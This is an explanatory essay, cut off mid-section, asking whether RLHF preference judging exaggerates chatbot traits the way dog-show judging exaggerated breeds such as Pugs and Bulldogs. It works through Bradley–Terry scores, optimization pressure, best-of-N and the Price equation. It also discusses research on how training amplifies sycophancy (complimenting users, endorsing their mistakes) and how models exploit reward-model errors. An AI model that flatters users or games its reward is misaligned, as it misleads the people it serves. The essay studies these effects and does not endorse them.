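# Does preference judging exaggerate AI outputs the way show judging exaggerates animal breeds?

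## What are preference judging and show judging?

Preference judging means comparing two or more answers to the same prompt and choosing the best one. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models to give answers that win these comparisons, and they rank finished models in much the same way. Show judging means ranking pedigree animals by how closely they match a written ideal for their breed. Breeders consider these rankings when deciding which animals to mate. Critics of dog shows say that judges' tastes have pushed some breeds toward extreme bodies. Critics of preference judging similarly say that it makes chatbots' answers too long, too confident and too flattering.

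### From one choice to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. After this stage, the model tends to continue a prompt without really answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had completed only this first stage, gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and dates of office in two sentences.

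Part of that later training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good example answers and train the model to produce similar ones. This works less well for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, where no single answer is correct. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For these reasons, developers also collect people's judgments of which answer is better.

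Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL's answer was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more accurate, since Zuma left office in 2018, but also more cautious and longer, at 33 words to two. We can't tell from the choice alone which of these differences led the person to prefer it.

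The people who make these choices, called raters, include paid workers and ordinary users to whom a chatbot occasionally shows two answers at once. Some early projects asked raters to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it, as Lambert notes in the 2026 text of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also stresses that the winning answer need not be good, since both answers may be wrong and the rater still picks the less wrong one.

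To turn wins and losses into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then eᵃ is 7.39, eᵇ is 2.72, and A should win 7.39 / 10.11 of the time, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the gap counts. A gap of 2 gives 88%, while a faint preference, 55 wins in 100, corresponds to a gap of just 0.2. Developers run the formula in reverse. They start from the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable, so that if raters had picked A 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap would be about 1.

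Developers can't gather a hundred choices about every answer a model might give, so they train a reward model, which assigns a score to any answer, including those no rater has seen. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues set out, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, with weights chosen to best predict which answer in each pair won. This is one step where the reward model can start to favor a trait that raters didn't want. If longer answers win more often and no other feature accounts for it, length gets a positive weight, whether raters wanted length or only something that tends to come with it.

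Next, developers adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. They do not let it chase the score without limit, because the reward model is only an approximation and has errors to exploit. The usual objective is

average score − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

where the distance, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved. The symbol β stands for optimization pressure: the larger it is, the less the distance costs and the harder training pursues the score. (Many papers use the same letter for the weight on the distance, which reverses its meaning.) With a large β even a small gap between two scores can move a great deal of probability from one answer to the other, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out.

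The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies keep updating the preference data and the reward models, and rarely run RLHF as the single pass shown in textbook diagrams. Developers also prefer to have raters choose among answers from the model being trained, or a closely related one. Lambert mentions that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Raters in later rounds therefore choose among answers that earlier raters' choices have already shaped, and this part of the process most invites comparison with breeding.

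### Shortcuts, model judges and leaderboards

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variation on this procedure that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes each winning answer more probable, relative to the starting model, and each losing answer less probable. It is based on the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a bias in the choices can reach the language model this way too.

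Best-of-N draws N answers to a prompt from a language model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without further training the language model. A larger N gives a better chance of finding a strong answer, but Liu and colleagues warn that it also makes it easier to find one that scores well only because the reward model is mistaken. Best-of-N is convenient for experiments because a researcher can increase the selection pressure just by raising N.

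A model judge is a language model that replaces a human rater at far lower cost. In Constitutional AI, an influential early method, a model writes two answers and an AI evaluator picks one using a written set of principles. Liu and colleagues report that training on a model judge's choices can work as well as training on human choices in summarization and dialogue. They also caution that a model judge's bias or overconfidence can distort the result.

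Preference judging is only part of training. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones, without anyone judging which reads better. These checks do not cover tone, style or general helpfulness, so preference judging has the most influence over how an answer is written, which includes most of what makes it long, confident or flattering.

Public leaderboards also use comparisons to rank finished models. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes before the site reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. Arena presents the scores in the same range as chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning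 about 64% of the time.

Votes can affect models as well as rank them. Companies enter unreleased versions under codenames, and according to the FAQ, users' feedback can influence which versions go forward. In an earlier message, Arena, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models. Arena sells evaluations to those developers, so it has an interest in appearing influential. Still, users and developers pay attention to the site. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports more than 82 million votes by mid-2026, and The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch a model.

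### One dog at a show

The relevant dog shows are conformation shows, which assess how well a dog's build, movement and temperament fit its breed. Judges compare each dog with its breed standard, a written description of the ideal animal that The Kennel Club's *Breed standards* calls "a picture in words". The Kennel Club, the British registry for pedigree dogs, requires judges at every breed show it licenses to use its standards.

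The American Kennel Club's *The Road to Best in Show* describes the order of events at a large American show. A fourteen-month-old male Pug, for example, first enters a class for male Pugs between twelve and eighteen months old, where the judge places the best four. If he comes first, he competes against the winners of the other male classes. The winner becomes Winners Dog and earns points toward the title of champion. The Winners Dog then competes for Best of Breed against the top female from the classes and dogs that are already champions. The Best of Breed winner competes against other toy breeds in the toy group, and the winners of the seven breed groups compete for Best in Show.

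Our Pug needs fifteen points for the title. A show awards a dog at most five, so he must win at three or more shows. He also needs two "majors", which are wins worth three or more points, and his points must come from at least three different judges. A win earns more points when more dogs of his sex and breed compete that day.

Judges say that they measure each dog against the standard, not against the other dogs. In the American Kennel Club's *How does a dog win a dog show*, the judge Elliott Weiss describes comparing dogs with a mental picture of perfection. But another judge in the same article, Jason Hoke, says that "in the end, you have to pick one through four", and puts the time for a decision at two minutes. A judge can compare each dog with the ideal and still have to rank the dogs that turned up. When several fit the standard well, whatever separates first from second may be something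 the standard leaves vague or doesn't mention. *Battle of the Sexes in Best of Breed* (Wilson, Kasbarian and colleagues, 2018) lists some candidates: the dog's "showiness", the handler's skill, and the judge's own liking for a particular type within the breed.

Their own data contain a pattern of this sort. At 18 shows in Sydney in 2015 and 2016, males made up 48% of the entries from a selection of toy and giant breeds but won 63% of the 137 Best of Breed titles. Wilson and colleagues could not tell whether the standards implicitly describe males, judges like bigger dogs, the ring routine favours males, or breeders leave their best females at home. Some dogs also won more than once, so the 137 titles are not all independent. As with the answers about South African presidents, it is easier to find that one kind wins more often than to find out why.

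Shows affect a breed mainly through the breeding that follows them. They began as a way for breeders to evaluate breeding stock, and Weiss still asks himself in the ring which dog he would breed from. A male can father far more puppies than a female can bear. In records of American Labradors, *Retrospective Analysis for Genetic Improvement of Hip Joints of Cohort Labrador Retrievers* found one sire with 807 puppies, while the most prolific mother had 34. *Trends in genetic diversity for all Kennel Club registered pedigree dog breeds* found such "popular sires" in every British breed with enough data. If breeders seek out champions, a few judges' decisions can therefore affect much of the next generation.

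It is less clear how much a show title raises demand for a dog's offspring. Wilson and colleagues describe the overuse of champion sires as a known problem, and they cite a survey in which breeders said they mainly considered build, size, pedigree and temperament when choosing a sire. But they also write that the influence of show success on that choice needs more study. Counts of puppies don't settle the question, because a dog may be popular for his hips or pedigree rather than his show wins.

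### Three claims to keep apart

The complaint about exaggeration, in dogs or in chatbots, bundles together three claims:

- (a) Judges prefer more of the trait.
- (b) Training or breeding on their choices increases the trait.
- (c) The increase goes past what serves the user or the animal.

A change in a trait counts as escalation only when all three are true, that is, when the trait moves in one direction, round after round, past the point of benefit. Each can be true while another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

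For (a), counting wins is not enough, because traits occur together. For example, GPT-4's longer answer was also the correct one. Useful evidence comes from comparisons that vary one trait and hold the others constant, or from statistics that adjust for the others.

Claim (b) needs measurements before and after. Show judges' preference for a trait doesn't change a breed if the winners leave no more offspring than the losers, or if puppies don't inherit the trait. In a language model, a small β may keep a judge's bias from having much effect. The trait may also grow for another reason. If developers lengthen the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers will probably get longer too, even without a judge.

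Claim (c) is the hardest to support, because the judges' choices cannot establish it. Raters may prefer longer answers because longer answers are more useful. People in both fields recognise the problem of exaggeration. Liu and colleagues describe "overly verbose, or stylistically exaggerated outputs" that a reward model scores highly and people judge to be poor. Every British breed standard opens with an instruction to breeders and judges to avoid exaggerations that would harm a dog's health, welfare or soundness (quoted in Dog News, 2013). But deciding that a trait has gone too far requires a test that doesn't depend on the judges' preferences. For a dog, that might be whether it can breathe and walk comfortably. For an answer, it might be whether the facts are right, whether the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, or whether the person who asked ends up better informed.

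## How does show judging exaggerate the features of breeds?

Critics of dog shows argue that ordinary judging can push a breed to extremes when the written standard is vague, one dog has to win, and breeders breed heavily from the winners. They rarely accuse judges of wanting unhealthy dogs.

### An ideal without a limit

Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, collected the words that the British and American kennel clubs used for the muzzles, faces and noses of eight flat-faced breeds. The British club mostly asked for "relatively short". The American club sometimes asked for more, such as an "extremely short" face for the Bulldog and nose for the French Bulldog. Only two of the sixteen descriptions included a number, and both set a maximum muzzle length. The American description of the Boston Terrier limited the muzzle to about a third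 of the length of the skull, and a Shih Tzu's was ideally to be no more than an inch. The closest to a minimum was the British requirement that a Pekingese's muzzle "must be evident".

Standards for tails could be just as open-ended. *Inherited defects in pedigree dogs. Part 1* (Asher, Diesel and colleagues, 2009) quotes the British standard for the Pug, which called for a tail "curled as tightly as possible over hip". A breeder can always try for a tighter curl, even though screw and curly tails are associated with malformed vertebrae.

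If a judge faces ten Pugs with short muzzles, all ten fit the breed description, so the description can't separate first place from tenth. The Pug with the shortest muzzle is easy to notice, and the word "short" sets no minimum length. If he wins, becomes a champion and fathers a hundred puppies, their muzzles will tend to be a little shorter than the breed's average, and some of them will be in the ring a few years later. A judge who learned what a Pug looks like from this generation may find a muzzle normal that would have stood out in the last one. How far the breed shifts each generation depends on how strongly puppies inherit the trait, a relationship that geneticists express in the breeder's equation.

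Some people inside the sport say that judging rewards exaggeration. The artist Marcia Schlehr wrote an essay on breeding for extremes for the show magazine *Dogs in Review*. According to *Evolution or excess* (2010), a blog post about the essay, she explained that people tend to pick the extreme animal that stands out, and that a show can have only one winner. Cavanaugh, a former vice-president of the American Kennel Club who judged at the Westminster show before leaving to run a rival registry, gave a similar account in WhoWhatWhy's *The Cruel Cost of Extreme Dog Breeding*. He admitted that he too had "let this go on", and he began his explanation with a judge looking at ten Pekingese side by side. Both accounts are critics' recollections. A proper test might be to show judges pictures of the same dog with its muzzle lengthened or shortened, and see which they place first.

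In the last step, breeders mate the winning dogs. In 2009 the Associate Parliamentary Group for Animal Welfare, based in the British Parliament, published *A Healthier Future for Pedigree Dogs Report*. It describes breeders using winning sires extensively, with no restriction on how often they may use one, and recommends a limit. But the group didn't report how many puppies champions sired, so it remains unclear how much a show title adds to a sire's popularity.

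The group's example of exaggeration is the Bulldog. After Parliament banned bull-baiting in 1835, the breed no longer had a job, and it began to develop a larger head and a flatter face that judges and breeders found more attractive. But kennel clubs and written standards are only about 150 years old, so people may have started reshaping the Bulldog before it had a written standard.

### Skulls across a century

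*The pace of morphological change* (Drake and Klingenberg, 2008) compared museum skulls of St Bernards spanning nearly 120 years, from the 1880s onward, and found that their shape had changed steadily toward features specified in the breed standard. The trend appeared to be continuing. The study used geometric morphometrics, which records the positions of matching points on each skull and removes differences in size, position and rotation, leaving only shape. Big dogs often have differently proportioned skulls from small ones, so the study also checked whether St Bernards had simply become larger. Skull size showed no consistent trend, and the change in shape did not match the differences that normally come with size or age.

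In *Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs*, Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra (2018) took simpler measurements of 72 St Bernard skulls from 1885 to 2012. Earlier researchers had also used some of these skulls. The fitted rates imply that the palate became about 6% broader and the skull about 9% higher over those 127 years. The snout also tilted upward relative to the base of the skull. Individual dogs varied widely, and time accounted for only 12% of the variation in palate breadth and 14% in skull height.

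They also measured skulls from eleven other breeds and found no significant change in any of them. The 17 French Bulldog skulls, from 1933 to 1995, didn't get shorter, but the breed may have been flat-faced enough already, and skull length is a crude stand-in for muzzle length. In the Bull Terrier, known for its egg-shaped head, the snout does seem to turn down more in later skulls, but with only 17 of them the trend could be chance. No breed except the St Bernard had more than 30 skulls, so the study could easily have missed real changes.

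English breeders had selected Newfoundlands for a domed skull, but the study's eight Newfoundland skulls came from Switzerland, where people preferred a more natural look, and showed no such change. That would fit the show-ring explanation, since the breed changed less where people didn't favor the exaggerated shape, though eight skulls are very few.

A change in a breed's skull also doesn't prove that show judging caused it. Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra measured the skulls of 27 wild wolves from around Saint Petersburg and found that skull length fell by about 7% between 1959 and 2015. Across the whole study, dogs' skulls changed no faster than those of wild animals. Shows didn't create most of the variety among dogs either. Natural History Museum Bern's *Domestic dogs* describes a study in *Science* that traced distinct forms of dog deep into prehistory.

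The St Bernards stand out because they changed in the direction of the written ideal for more than a century. This is good evidence that people selected for the standard's features and got more of them. It is weaker evidence of the judges' influence, because neither study compared winners with losers, and breeders read the same standard. Neither study tested the dogs' health.

### Short muzzles and breathing

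Packer and colleagues did test health. They studied brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS, in which soft tissue blocks a dog's airway. Breeding for a flat face shortens the bones of the skull, but the palate, tongue and other soft parts don't shrink to match. Dogs with BOAS may struggle to exercise, overheat easily and sometimes collapse. To measure how flat a face was, the researchers used the craniofacial ratio:

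craniofacial ratio = length of muzzle / length of the rest of the head

The muzzle was measured with a soft tape from the tip of the nose to between the eyes, and the rest of the head from there to the back of the skull. A ratio of 0.1 means the muzzle is a tenth as long as the rest of the head.

The study's first sample was 700 dogs of 97 breeds that came to the Royal Veterinary College's animal hospital in Hertfordshire for any reason. Seventy had brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), a breathing disorder of short-faced dogs. Vets had formally diagnosed half of these, and the researchers identified the rest from narrow nostrils and owners' answers about breathing. More than 80% of dogs with a ratio of muzzle length to skull length below 0.1 had the disorder, and no dog with a ratio of 0.5 or more did.

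| Breed | Dogs | Median ratio | With BOAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pug | 32 | 0.08 | 88% |
| French Bulldog | 13 | 0.19 | 70% |
| Shih Tzu | 13 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Bulldog | 16 | 0.22 | 63% |
| Cavalier King Charles Spaniel | 26 | 0.39 | 4% |
| Staffordshire Bull Terrier | 16 | 0.50 | 6% |

Hospital patients may be sicker than other dogs, so the team then visited 154 short-muzzled dogs outside the hospital, most of them at breeders' homes. A vet examined each dog before and after a five-minute walk and judged that 59 had BOAS. The two samples gave very similar estimates. At a ratio of 0.1, a slim-necked dog of no particular breed had an estimated 69% chance of BOAS in the first sample and 68% in the second. At a ratio of 0.2, the chances were 31% and 32%.

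The table also shows that muzzle length isn't the only factor. French Bulldogs and Shih Tzus had almost the same ratio, yet BOAS was far more common in the French Bulldogs (both groups were small). Some very flat-faced dogs also breathed normally. It is less certain how much a slightly longer muzzle helps within a breed. In Packer and colleagues' model, a Pug's risk was 95% with the shortest muzzle they saw and 48% with the longest. But *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome*, a 2017 study of many more Pugs, French Bulldogs and Bulldogs, found only a weak link with the ratio, and only in one of the three breeds. Dogs within each breed differed too little in muzzle length for it to predict much. *BOAS in the Boston Terrier* (2024), however, found clearly shorter muzzles among the affected dogs. Flat-faced breeds have far more trouble breathing, but breeding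 from the least flat-faced Pugs may help less than the comparison between breeds suggests.

Other features carry risks too. Asher and colleagues searched the veterinary literature on Britain's 50 most popular breeds and listed 396 inherited disorders. Features that breeders select for directly caused 63 of these disorders and made another 21 worse. Each of the 50 breeds had at least one feature that predisposed it to a disorder. Under the Dalmatian standard, for instance, patches of colour were "unacceptable", although Dalmatians with patches are less likely to be deaf.

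The evidence is weaker than those totals suggest. Asher and colleagues counted a breed as predisposed if any source reported it, even if another source disagreed, and they couldn't find the prevalence of most disorders. The other 312 disorders had no known link to the dogs' build. Judges who reward extreme bodies can't be the direct cause of these disorders, and inbreeding is a more likely cause.

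An independent inquiry divided the causes in a similar way. In 2008 the BBC documentary *Pedigree Dogs Exposed* accused breeders of producing sick dogs, and The Kennel Club and the charity Dogs Trust asked the Cambridge biologist Patrick Bateson to investigate. Animal Welfare's *Recent Reports and Comments* (2010) explains that Bateson gathered written evidence and interviewed scientists, vets, breeders and others. His public statement, reproduced in *Bateson Report now available* (2010), named "fashions for extreme conformations" as one cause of suffering, alongside inbreeding and negligent puppy farms. The report called for new breed standards that favoured healthier bodies. The inquiry compiled informed opinion and existing research, but it did not measure how much of the damage came from shows.

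### Six winners at Crufts

In 2012 The Kennel Club introduced an almost direct test of judges' choices. At Crufts, its annual show in Birmingham, independent vets examined the Best of Breed winners from 15 breeds that the club considered at risk from exaggerated features. Each winner had to pass to compete in its group. Nine passed and six failed. MRCVSonline's *Crufts BOB veterinary checks stop six* lists the six as a Basset Hound, a Bulldog, a Clumber Spaniel, a Mastiff, a Neapolitan Mastiff and a Pekingese.

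A judge had chosen each of these dogs as the best of its breed at the country's most famous show. Vetstreet's *Veterinarians Kick Out Champion Purebreds at Crufts Dog Show For Poor Health* reports that the Pekingese came from the same breeders as the one that had won Best in Show at Westminster a month earlier. The Vetstreet writer, also a vet, thought the Westminster dog had visibly struggled to breathe as he walked.

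The checks show that a dog can win and still fail a basic health examination, but not that judges preferred less healthy dogs, because the vets didn't examine the losers. If four in ten of all the dogs from the 15 breeds at Crufts would have failed, the judges had only failed to screen out a problem that was already common. The club had also picked those breeds because it was worried about them, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate among dogs in general.

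Exhibitors were furious, and Rushby's *United Kingdom Review 2012* mentions talk of boycotts. Greer (2012), a vet who works with pedigree breeders, had warned in *Crufts* against letting vets overrule judges and called the results "disappointing and harmful". The Kennel Club kept the vet checks. Under the rules in its *What is Breed Watch?*, dogs from the breeds of greatest concern must also pass one before the club confirms a champion's title.

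In 2022, a Bulldog from Spain won Best of Breed at Crufts. The Kennel Club conceded in its *Statement about the Best of Breed Bulldog at Crufts 2022* that he might look "less moderate" than other recent winners. But he had passed the vet's check and had an excellent result in a breathing assessment that the club runs with the University of Cambridge. If the assessment was right, the judge chose a more extreme-looking dog without choosing a sicker one. His puppies could still have trouble breathing if they inherited the shape of his face but not the traits that let him breathe well.

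### Buyers and closed registers

Flat faces also appeal to people who aren't judges. Packer and colleagues attribute some of the appeal of flat-faced breeds to their childlike features, and demand for these breeds has risen sharply. Asher and colleagues report that yearly registrations of Pugs rose by 449% between 1998 and 2007. Presumably many of the buyers wanted a pet and had no interest in shows.

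More demand for Pugs produces more Pugs, but not necessarily flatter ones. If buyers will pay more for the flattest puppies, though, breeders have a reason to produce them even without dog shows. Health problems may do little to restrain this demand. In Asher and colleagues' data, breeds with more disorders due to their build were not significantly more or less popular. Owners also often take noisy breathing for normal behaviour in a flat-faced dog, according to Packer and colleagues, so they may not recognise the problem even after buying the dog.

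Comparing dogs from show kennels with dogs from breeders who sell only to pet owners could separate the two causes. Packer and colleagues' two samples only approximate this comparison. The Pugs in the second sample, which came mainly from breeders, had a median ratio of 0.12, compared with 0.08 for those at the hospital. If anything, that counts against the idea that show breeders produce the flattest-faced Pugs. But the hospital treated BOAS and so attracted dogs with breathing trouble, and the second sample mixed show dogs with others.

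Mating relatives makes puppies more uniform and inherited disease more likely, but unlike the preferences of judges or buyers, it doesn't by itself favour a short muzzle over a long one. Someone has to choose which relatives to mate. A closed register, which accepts only puppies whose parents are already on it, can then make that choice hard to undo. Among the Japanese Chins that Packer and colleagues measured, even the longest muzzle, with a ratio of 0.13, carried an estimated 83% risk of BOAS, so a breeder who wanted a healthier Chin would have had almost nothing to select from. In *Some practical solutions to welfare problems in dog breeding* (1999), McGreevy and Nicholas had already suggested reviewing the standards and letting new dogs into closed registers.

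### Rewriting the standards

The Kennel Club responded to the documentary before Bateson had finished his inquiry. The Independent reported in 2010 that the club had introduced new standards for 209 breeds the year before. The club also started Breed Watch, a programme through which judges and breeders report worrying changes in a breed. Except in special cases, it stopped registering puppies from matings between parent and offspring or brother and sister.

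Packer and colleagues found that the word "short" remained after this revision, usually as "relatively short". They wanted numerical limits. In its *Policy position on extreme conformation* (2018), the British Veterinary Association also wanted numerical limits, and it asked judges to place only dogs with a healthy build. A number would keep the meaning of "short" from changing as the dogs change, but choosing one is hard. Packer and colleagues estimated that eliminating BOAS would mean breeding only from dogs with a ratio of at least 0.5. Even a limit that accepted a 50% risk would exclude dogs at about 0.2 or below, including the average French Bulldog. Limits like these would effectively end several breeds.

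There are some signs that judging has changed. The *Pedigree Dogs Exposed* blog is critical of dog shows, but its post on the *Bulldog Breed Council statement* (2012) acknowledged that Bulldogs had become longer-legged and more athletic, and that judges had become much less likely to reward dogs that gasped and waddled. It said the muzzles were still far too short. *Progress in purebred dog health since the Bateson report of 2010*, a 2014 editorial, said it was too early to show lasting improvement and that doing so might take decades.

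These are impressions of a few years' dogs, and they don't establish that muzzles have become longer. Establishing that would require measuring the same breeds before and after the 2009 revision, as Drake and Klingenberg did across generations of St Bernards. Both of Packer and colleagues' samples date from after the revision. Researchers still treated flat faces as a problem in 2026. *A solution right under our nose?*, published that year, lists breed standards and prolonged inbreeding among the causes, and reports that crossbreeding very flat-faced dogs produced healthier dogs without harming their behaviour or their relationship with their owners.

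## How can a slight preference become a large trait?

Suppose half of a language model's answers compliment the user, and judges prefer an answer with a compliment 57% of the time. Training on these choices could raise the share of complimentary answers to 57%, 80% or 94%, even if the judges' taste stays the same. The result depends on β, which sets the optimization pressure. A trait such as length can keep growing for as long as the judges, or the reward model trained on their choices, reward more of it.

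### How training reweights answers

The training objective balances a high average score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible balance has a simple form. For each prompt, training multiplies the starting probability of every answer by a weight,

weight = e^(β × reward)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this form to work out how training changes any trait. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. The penalty keeps lower-scoring answers in use, and more of them when β is small.

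In the example, the Bradley–Terry model turns a win rate of 57% into a score gap of 0.28, the natural logarithm of 57/43. If nothing else affects the score, answers with a compliment score 0.28 and the others score 0. At β = 1, their weights are 1.33 and 1. Since the two kinds of answer were originally equally common, those with a compliment now make up 1.33 / 2.33, or 57%. Each further unit of β multiplies the odds of a compliment by 1.33 again.

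| β | Odds of a compliment | Share of answers with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 4.1 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 16.8 to 1 | 94% |

At β = 1 the model pays compliments exactly as often as the judges choose them. Going further is what we should expect from a procedure that pursues a high score. Someone betting on a coin that lands heads 57% of the time should bet on heads every time, not on 57% of the tosses. (A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.)

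The same reasoning works for any trait that we can express as a number. After training, the trait's average is the average of trait × weight, divided by the average weight. Subtracting the old average gives

change in the trait's average = covariance(trait, weight) / average weight

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. In the example at β = 1, with a compliment counted as 1 and its absence as 0, the average weight is 1.163, the average of trait × weight is 0.663, and the product of the averages is 0.581. The covariance is therefore 0.081. Dividing it by the average weight gives 0.07, which matches the seven-point rise from 50% to 57%.

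This is the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues, and it holds even if judges don't care about the trait. If correct answers happen to be longer, rewarding only correctness will make answers longer.

### The same formula in breeding

Biologists have used this formula for about fifty years. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived an equation for how a trait's average changes between parents and offspring. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the part due to selection as

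change due to selection = covariance(fitness, trait) / average fitness

where an animal's fitness is its contribution to the next generation. In preference training, an answer's weight takes the place of fitness. An answer with twice the average weight becomes twice as common, much as a dog with twice the average number of puppies contributes twice the average share of the next generation.

The full Price equation has a second term for systematic differences between parents and their offspring. The reweighting formula has no such term, because an answer that becomes more probable is still the same answer, with the same length and the same compliments. Puppies, however, are not copies of their parents. Breeders allow for this with the breeder's equation:

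response to selection = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of their whole generation. Heritability is the proportion of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Suppose the muzzles in a group of Pugs average 20 mm, and breeders choose parents whose muzzles average 17 mm. The selection differential is −3 mm. With a heritability of 0.4, the puppies' muzzles should average 1.2 mm shorter than the previous generation's.

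*The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) derives the breeder's equation from the Price covariance. The equation assumes that the trait itself causes the difference in fitness, or at least that the calculation includes every genetically linked trait that does. This assumption can be reasonable when a breeder deliberately selects for a trait, but it often fails in the wild. Over 26 breeding seasons in Canberra, Hajduk and colleagues found that heavier fairy-wren nestlings were more likely to survive their first weeks out of the nest, but found no evidence that genes for weight were associated with survival. Some years and parts of the season seem to have been good for both weight and survival. Survivors can therefore be heavier than average without the next generation being heavier.

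Reweighting lacks this protection because the formula treats every trait of an answer as if its heritability were 1. The extra length of a correct answer therefore carries over in full.

The Price equation, which applies to both kinds of judging, identifies what to measure, chiefly how much a trait varies and how strongly it is associated with success. Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation follows from definitions and predicts nothing without further assumptions. It applies just as well to breeding for healthier dogs, so it doesn't prove that preference judging exaggerates answers as show judging exaggerates breeds.

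### When judges' choices raise a trait

Under weak pressure, the weight is close to 1 + β × reward, so the trait changes by about β times its covariance with the reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this gives Shapira and colleagues' mean-gap condition: the trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. (In their tests on public reward models, answers that endorsed a user's mistake had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts.)

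To trace this gap back to the judges, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it. They calculate the log-odds that the answer with the trait wins each pair, then average these over all mixed pairs. They call this average the mixed-pair bias statistic, and a positive value means that the judges' choices favor the trait. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the statistic equals the gap in average reward. In our example, both are 0.28.

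A trait can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose nine in ten compliments are tactful and win 60% of the time, while the tenth is creepy and wins 1% of the time. Compliments then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds are −0.09 because the creepy ones lose so heavily. Under very weak pressure, with β below about 0.1, compliments become slightly rarer. Above that, tactful compliments increase by more than creepy ones decrease. At β = 1, compliments appear in 57% of answers, and almost all of them are tactful.

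Strong pressure can also reverse a trend, because the highest scores come to dominate the average weight. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, every complimentary answer scores 1. Of the plain answers, 99% score 0 and the other 1%, which are brilliant, score 3. If half the answers start out complimentary, their share becomes 70% at β = 1, 60% at β = 2 and 20% at β = 3. A developer who tested only at β = 1 would wrongly expect β = 3 to raise the share too.

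Judges may also prefer C to B, B to D, and D to C, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, in which the mixed-pair statistic is clearly positive, at 0.32, but the best-fitting reward slightly disfavors the trait. They prove that the statistic still gives the right direction if it is large enough compared with the formula's average error in predicting the judges' choices.

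For a trait that an answer has or lacks, the covariance formula becomes

change in share = share with × share without × difference in average weight / average weight

where the difference is between answers with the trait and answers without it. The first two factors explain why change slows and stops. When half of the answers contain a compliment, their product is 0.25, and one unit of β adds seven percentage points. At 94% it is about 0.05, and another unit adds little more than one point. If every answer has a compliment, or none does, the product is zero and no amount of pressure can change the share. A breeder who wants longer muzzles in Japanese Chins has the same problem. Rare traits also start slowly. One that begins in 1% of answers reaches only about 14% at β = 10.

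### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N follows a similar formula, except that the weight depends on an answer's rank. If an answer's rank is the proportion of possible answers that score no higher, then

change in the trait's average = N × covariance(trait, rank^(N−1))

When the best of 16 answers is selected, an answer at the 90th percentile has about a 0.2 chance (0.9¹⁵) of being chosen, while one at the 50th percentile has a 0.00003 chance.

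Best-of-4 selection uses only the rank of each answer, so the size of a preference can matter little. Suppose that every complimentary answer scores slightly above every plain one. Best-of-4 then picks a complimentary answer unless all four lack a compliment, which happens one time in sixteen. The resulting share of complimentary answers is 94%, the same as training reached with β = 10, and it would not change if the score advantage were 28 instead of 0.28. Normally other qualities affect the score too, so many plain answers would outrank complimentary ones and a slight preference would have a much smaller effect.

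### Length with and without a limit

Unlike a share, which can't exceed 100%, an answer's length has no upper limit. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a standard deviation of 60, and the reward rises by 0.005 per token. An answer 60 tokens longer than another then scores 0.3 higher and wins 57% of the time, which is again a slight preference.

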